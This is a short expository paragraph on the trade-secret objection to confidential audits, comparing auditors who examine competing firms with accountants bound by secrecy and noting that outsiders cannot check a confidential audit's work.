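The trade-secret objection to audits is that an auditor might work for several competitors and carry knowledge from one to another. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish everything an auditor sees, but a weaker reason to keep it from her. Accountants routinely examine competing companies' confidential books under similar duties of secrecy. However, when the audit is confidential, outsiders can't check the auditor's work and have to rely on her competence and independence.
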